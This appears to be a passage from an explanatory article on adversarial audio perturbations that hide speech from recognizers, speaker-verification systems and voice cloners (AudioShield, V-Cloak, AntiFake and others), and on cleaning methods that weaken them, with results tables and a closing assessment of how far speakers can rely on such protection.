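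Chiquier and colleagues compare the result to a quiet air conditioner. The table shows word error rates on LibriSpeech. "Late PGD" computes a perturbation for speech that has already passed and applies it to the speech that follows, without accounting for the time needed to compute it.

| Added sound | DeepSpeech | DeepSpeech with denoiser | DeepSpeech, adversarially trained | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
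| None | 11.3% | 12.1% | 18.7% | 3.8% |
| White noise, same limit | 12.8% | 12.2% | 19.4% | 3.9% |
| Late PGD | 20.5% | 27.7% | 22.5% | 44.4% |
| Neural Voice Camouflage | 80.2% | 47.0% | 52.5% | 28.0% |

White noise with more than 12 times the amplitude of the camouflage raised DeepSpeech's error rate to only 47.1%. People made 4% more errors when transcribing the camouflaged speech than when transcribing ordinary speech.

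The 47.0% comes from a network that Chiquier and colleagues retrained with that denoiser in place. An eavesdropper who has stored the conversation can pick a denoiser later, when retraining the network can no longer change the sound that was played. The result on wav2vec 2.0, which wasn't used in training, is also much weaker, with most words still transcribed correctly. This fits Xie and colleagues' failure to transfer such perturbations to Whisper.

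The perturbations disrupted long words most. They made "remembered" almost unrecognizable to DeepSpeech, which still recognized common words such as "the" and "our" most of the time. This helps the speaker, since short common words reveal little. The tests in real rooms consist of a few example transcripts, so they don't establish how well the method works over the air.

### Altering a call before it leaves the device

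AudioShield, the system in *Whispering Under the Eaves* by Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), protects calls from an eavesdropper who intercepts them. It alters the microphone signal before it reaches the calling software:

altered speech = D(E(x) + δ)

E and D are the encoder and decoder of VITS, a speech synthesis network. The feature-vocoder attack on Whisper has a similar form but computes a new δ for every recording. AudioShield's δ is universal, so the program only has to run the encoder and decoder during a call.

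Jin and colleagues computed δ on DeepSpeech 2, searching for a change that makes the model transcribe any speech as "open the door". An extra term in the loss ties δ to the encoder's output for a synthetic recording of that phrase, which improves transfer. The phrase only guides the search. In the tests, protection counted as successful if the recognizer got at least half the characters wrong, whatever it wrote instead.

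| Recognizer | Success rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 91% | 90% |
| Amazon | 78% | 83% |
| iFLYTEK | 80% | 89% |
| Alibaba | 81% | 88% |
| Qwen-Audio | 77% | 99% |
| MooER | 80% | 98% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 85% | 97% |

The first four are commercial services, which had word error rates of 3% to 4% on unaltered speech. Qwen-Audio and MooER are built on large language models. AudioShield had no access to any of the seven, so its results are good evidence that untargeted protection can transfer. But "open the door" was one of the better phrases. Across ten phrases, the success rate on iFLYTEK averaged 71% and ranged from 56% to 82%.

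The perturbation also makes the speech sound worse. Listeners rated its quality 2.9 out of 5, though three earlier universal perturbations scored only 1.2 to 1.6. The listeners didn't transcribe the speech, so the study doesn't measure how many words a caller would miss. The processing adds 409 milliseconds of delay, which callers would probably notice.

In a live test with ten clips, AudioShield succeeded 87.5% of the time on average across the four commercial services. Results varied by speaker and location. For one speaker in a bedroom, it succeeded in only a quarter of attempts on Qwen-Audio.

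Smoothing the audio or lowering its sampling rate hardly weakened the protection. Passing it through AudioShield's own encoder and decoder a second time made the speech unintelligible to people too. Jin and colleagues did not test a recognizer trained on protected speech, which seems to me the most important omission. Their code is public, so an eavesdropper could protect thousands of recordings with known transcripts and train on those.

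An eavesdropper might also detect which calls are protected. The temporal dependency detector reached an area under the curve of 0.88 when it compared the first three quarters of a recording with the whole. Detection doesn't recover the words, but the eavesdropper could use it to choose which calls to give to a human listener.

*IO-RAE* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) protects stored recordings with a reversible perturbation. The perturbation hid chosen keywords from several recognizers, including a commercial one from Google, whereas the short sound silences one version of Whisper. Once the perturbation was removed, the recovered audio gave an error rate of 0%.

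### Hiding a voice from identification

Voice conversion can hide who is speaking, but then friends no longer recognize the voice. Deng, Teng and colleagues (2022), in *V-Cloak*, instead trained a network that changes the voiceprint a machine extracts while keeping the voice familiar to people. Its loss has four parts:

voiceprint loss + α · change in a recognizer's output + β · sound above the masking threshold + γ · ‖δ‖

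The second part keeps the words intelligible to speech recognizers, so the user can still dictate a message. Adding it lowered the average word error rate from 108% to 7.7%, compared with 6.2% for unaltered speech. The network takes about 11 milliseconds to process each second of audio.

V-Cloak can push the voiceprint away from the speaker's own or move it towards that of another person, who serves as a kind of key. Deng and colleagues tested it against adversaries with different knowledge. The table shows the equal error rate averaged over five speaker verification systems; 50% corresponds to guessing.

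| Situation | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| No protection | 6.8% |
| Adversary compares protected speech with clean samples | 46.1% |
| Adversary applies MP3 compression first | 36.8% |
| Adversary also runs the samples through V-Cloak, no target voice | 26.5% |
| Same, with a secret target voice | 42.6% |
| Same, with a target voice the adversary knows | 36.5% |

An adversary who has V-Cloak can apply it to known recordings of a person and compare the results with protected speech. If V-Cloak shifts each person's voiceprint in a consistent way, two protected recordings of the same person still resemble each other. Using a target voice makes this comparison less reliable because it moves everyone towards the same voiceprint. Protection was weaker than average in some cases. Without a target voice, the equal error rate was only 18.2% on one system.

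The perturbation is strong, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 8.4 dB at this setting. When 102 people rated how similar the protected voice sounded to the original, most ratings were between 7 and 10 out of 10. The participants listened through a small portable loudspeaker, which may have made the noise harder to hear than headphones would. A weaker setting, at 15.5 dB, still prevented a match with the speaker's clean samples 87.9% of the time.

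Deng and colleagues left two cases to future work: sound recorded in a room, and a verification system trained on protected speech. The second would be a serious test, because the adversary could learn which features of a voice survive the perturbation.

### Preventing a clone

Voice cloners usually take a few seconds of someone's speech, compute a speaker embedding and use it to generate new sentences. *AntiFake* (Yu, Zhai and Zhang, 2023) alters the recording so that this embedding describes a different voice. It searches for a perturbation δ to the recording x that increases the distance between g(x + δ) and g(x), where g is the encoder that computes the embedding, up to a threshold. A much larger distance could make the cloner produce silence or whistling, which would alert the adversary.

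The user doesn't know which encoder the cloner uses, so Yu and colleagues attacked four at once. They first collected 600 clones that passed speaker verification and sounded like the victim. After protection, at least 98.5% of clones failed each of three verification systems. Computing a perturbation takes about 200 seconds on one graphics card, which is fast enough for a recording but too slow for a live conversation. *VSMask* (2023) adapts the predictive method of Chiquier and colleagues to protect live speech from cloning.

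Tests on ElevenLabs, a commercial voice cloner, show why several encoders are necessary. Quality is an automatic score from 1 to 5 for the protected recording.

| Encoders attacked together | Clones stopped | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0–17% | 3.7–3.8 |
| Two | 85–89% | 3.6 |
| Three | 91–92% | 3.5 |
| Four | 98% | 3.4 |

Yu and colleagues also tried to remove the protection with filtering, rounding, resampling and mel inversion. Filtering weakened it most, but it also damaged the speech, and none of the resulting clones passed verification.

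Fan and colleagues tested AntiFake two years later with stronger cleaning methods and newer cloners. The protection had been computed against four of the cloners, but not against OpenVoice V2 and SeedVC. Even without cleaning, speaker verification accepted 33% to 46% of the clones from these two, compared with at most 6% from the other four. The two studies used different speakers and verification systems, but the later results show that a 98% success rate on one unseen product in 2023 did not guarantee similar protection against later ones.

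Cleaning the recordings made the protection much less effective. AudioPure, a diffusion method for defending classifiers, removes much of the perturbation but also makes different voices more alike. Fan and colleagues therefore added a second network that restores the lost detail. It uses a transcript and the average spectrum of each speech sound as a guide, because protection against cloning disturbs the voice much more than the words.

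This second network was trained only on ordinary recordings, paired with their cleaned versions. This works because protected and ordinary recordings are similar inputs to a cloner after AudioPure-style cleaning. An adversary can therefore train the network without knowing which protection the speaker will choose.

The table shows the share of clones that speaker verification accepted, averaged over the cloners. The ranges cover two verification systems. AttackVC and VoiceGuard are other protection methods.

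| Protection | No cleaning | AudioPure | Two-stage cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15–16% | 40–45% | 66–76% |
| AttackVC | 11% | 73–78% | 75–86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% | 66–71% | 72–83% |

In a test with 20 listeners, clones made after two-stage cleaning also sounded more like the real speaker than clones made from protected speech. AntiFake resisted AudioPure better than the other two, and WaveGuard's simple transformations did not help the adversary against AntiFake. These results are consistent with the original finding about simple transformations, but that finding provided little evidence about better ones.

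A speaker could try to account for the cleaning in advance. Fan and colleagues tested this by recomputing AttackVC's perturbations with the cleaning method in place, but verification still accepted more than 80% of the clones. The test covered one protection method and one cloner. The search either treated the cleaning as if it changed nothing or followed the gradient through only its first stage, and similar approximations have made other defenses look stronger than they were. A better search might work, but the speaker would still have to anticipate the cleaning method before publishing the recording.

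### What a speaker can rely on

These tools are most useful against bulk processing. An eavesdropper who feeds millions of calls to a standard recognizer is unlikely to clean each one, and AudioShield's results on seven unseen systems suggest that many of the transcripts would be useless. V-Cloak with a secret target voice offers similar protection against automatic speaker matching. In both cases, some recordings will probably still be transcribed or matched correctly, and the number will probably grow as the adversary's models change.

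Stopping an attacker who wants to clone one particular person's voice is a different problem, because the attacker needs only one success. Suppose protection stops 98% of clones and the attacker tries 20 protected clips. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one clone succeeds is about 33%, even if the attacker doesn't try to remove the perturbations. The attacker could also use an old clip that was never protected.

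Ning Zhang, AntiFake's senior author, expects the general strategy to keep working but told WashU, the university where the team developed the tool, that "the engineering specifics may need to shift". That is reasonable for protecting future recordings, but later changes don't help a recording that is already public. A perturbation that seems to make speech safe is therefore not a good reason to post something one would otherwise have kept private.
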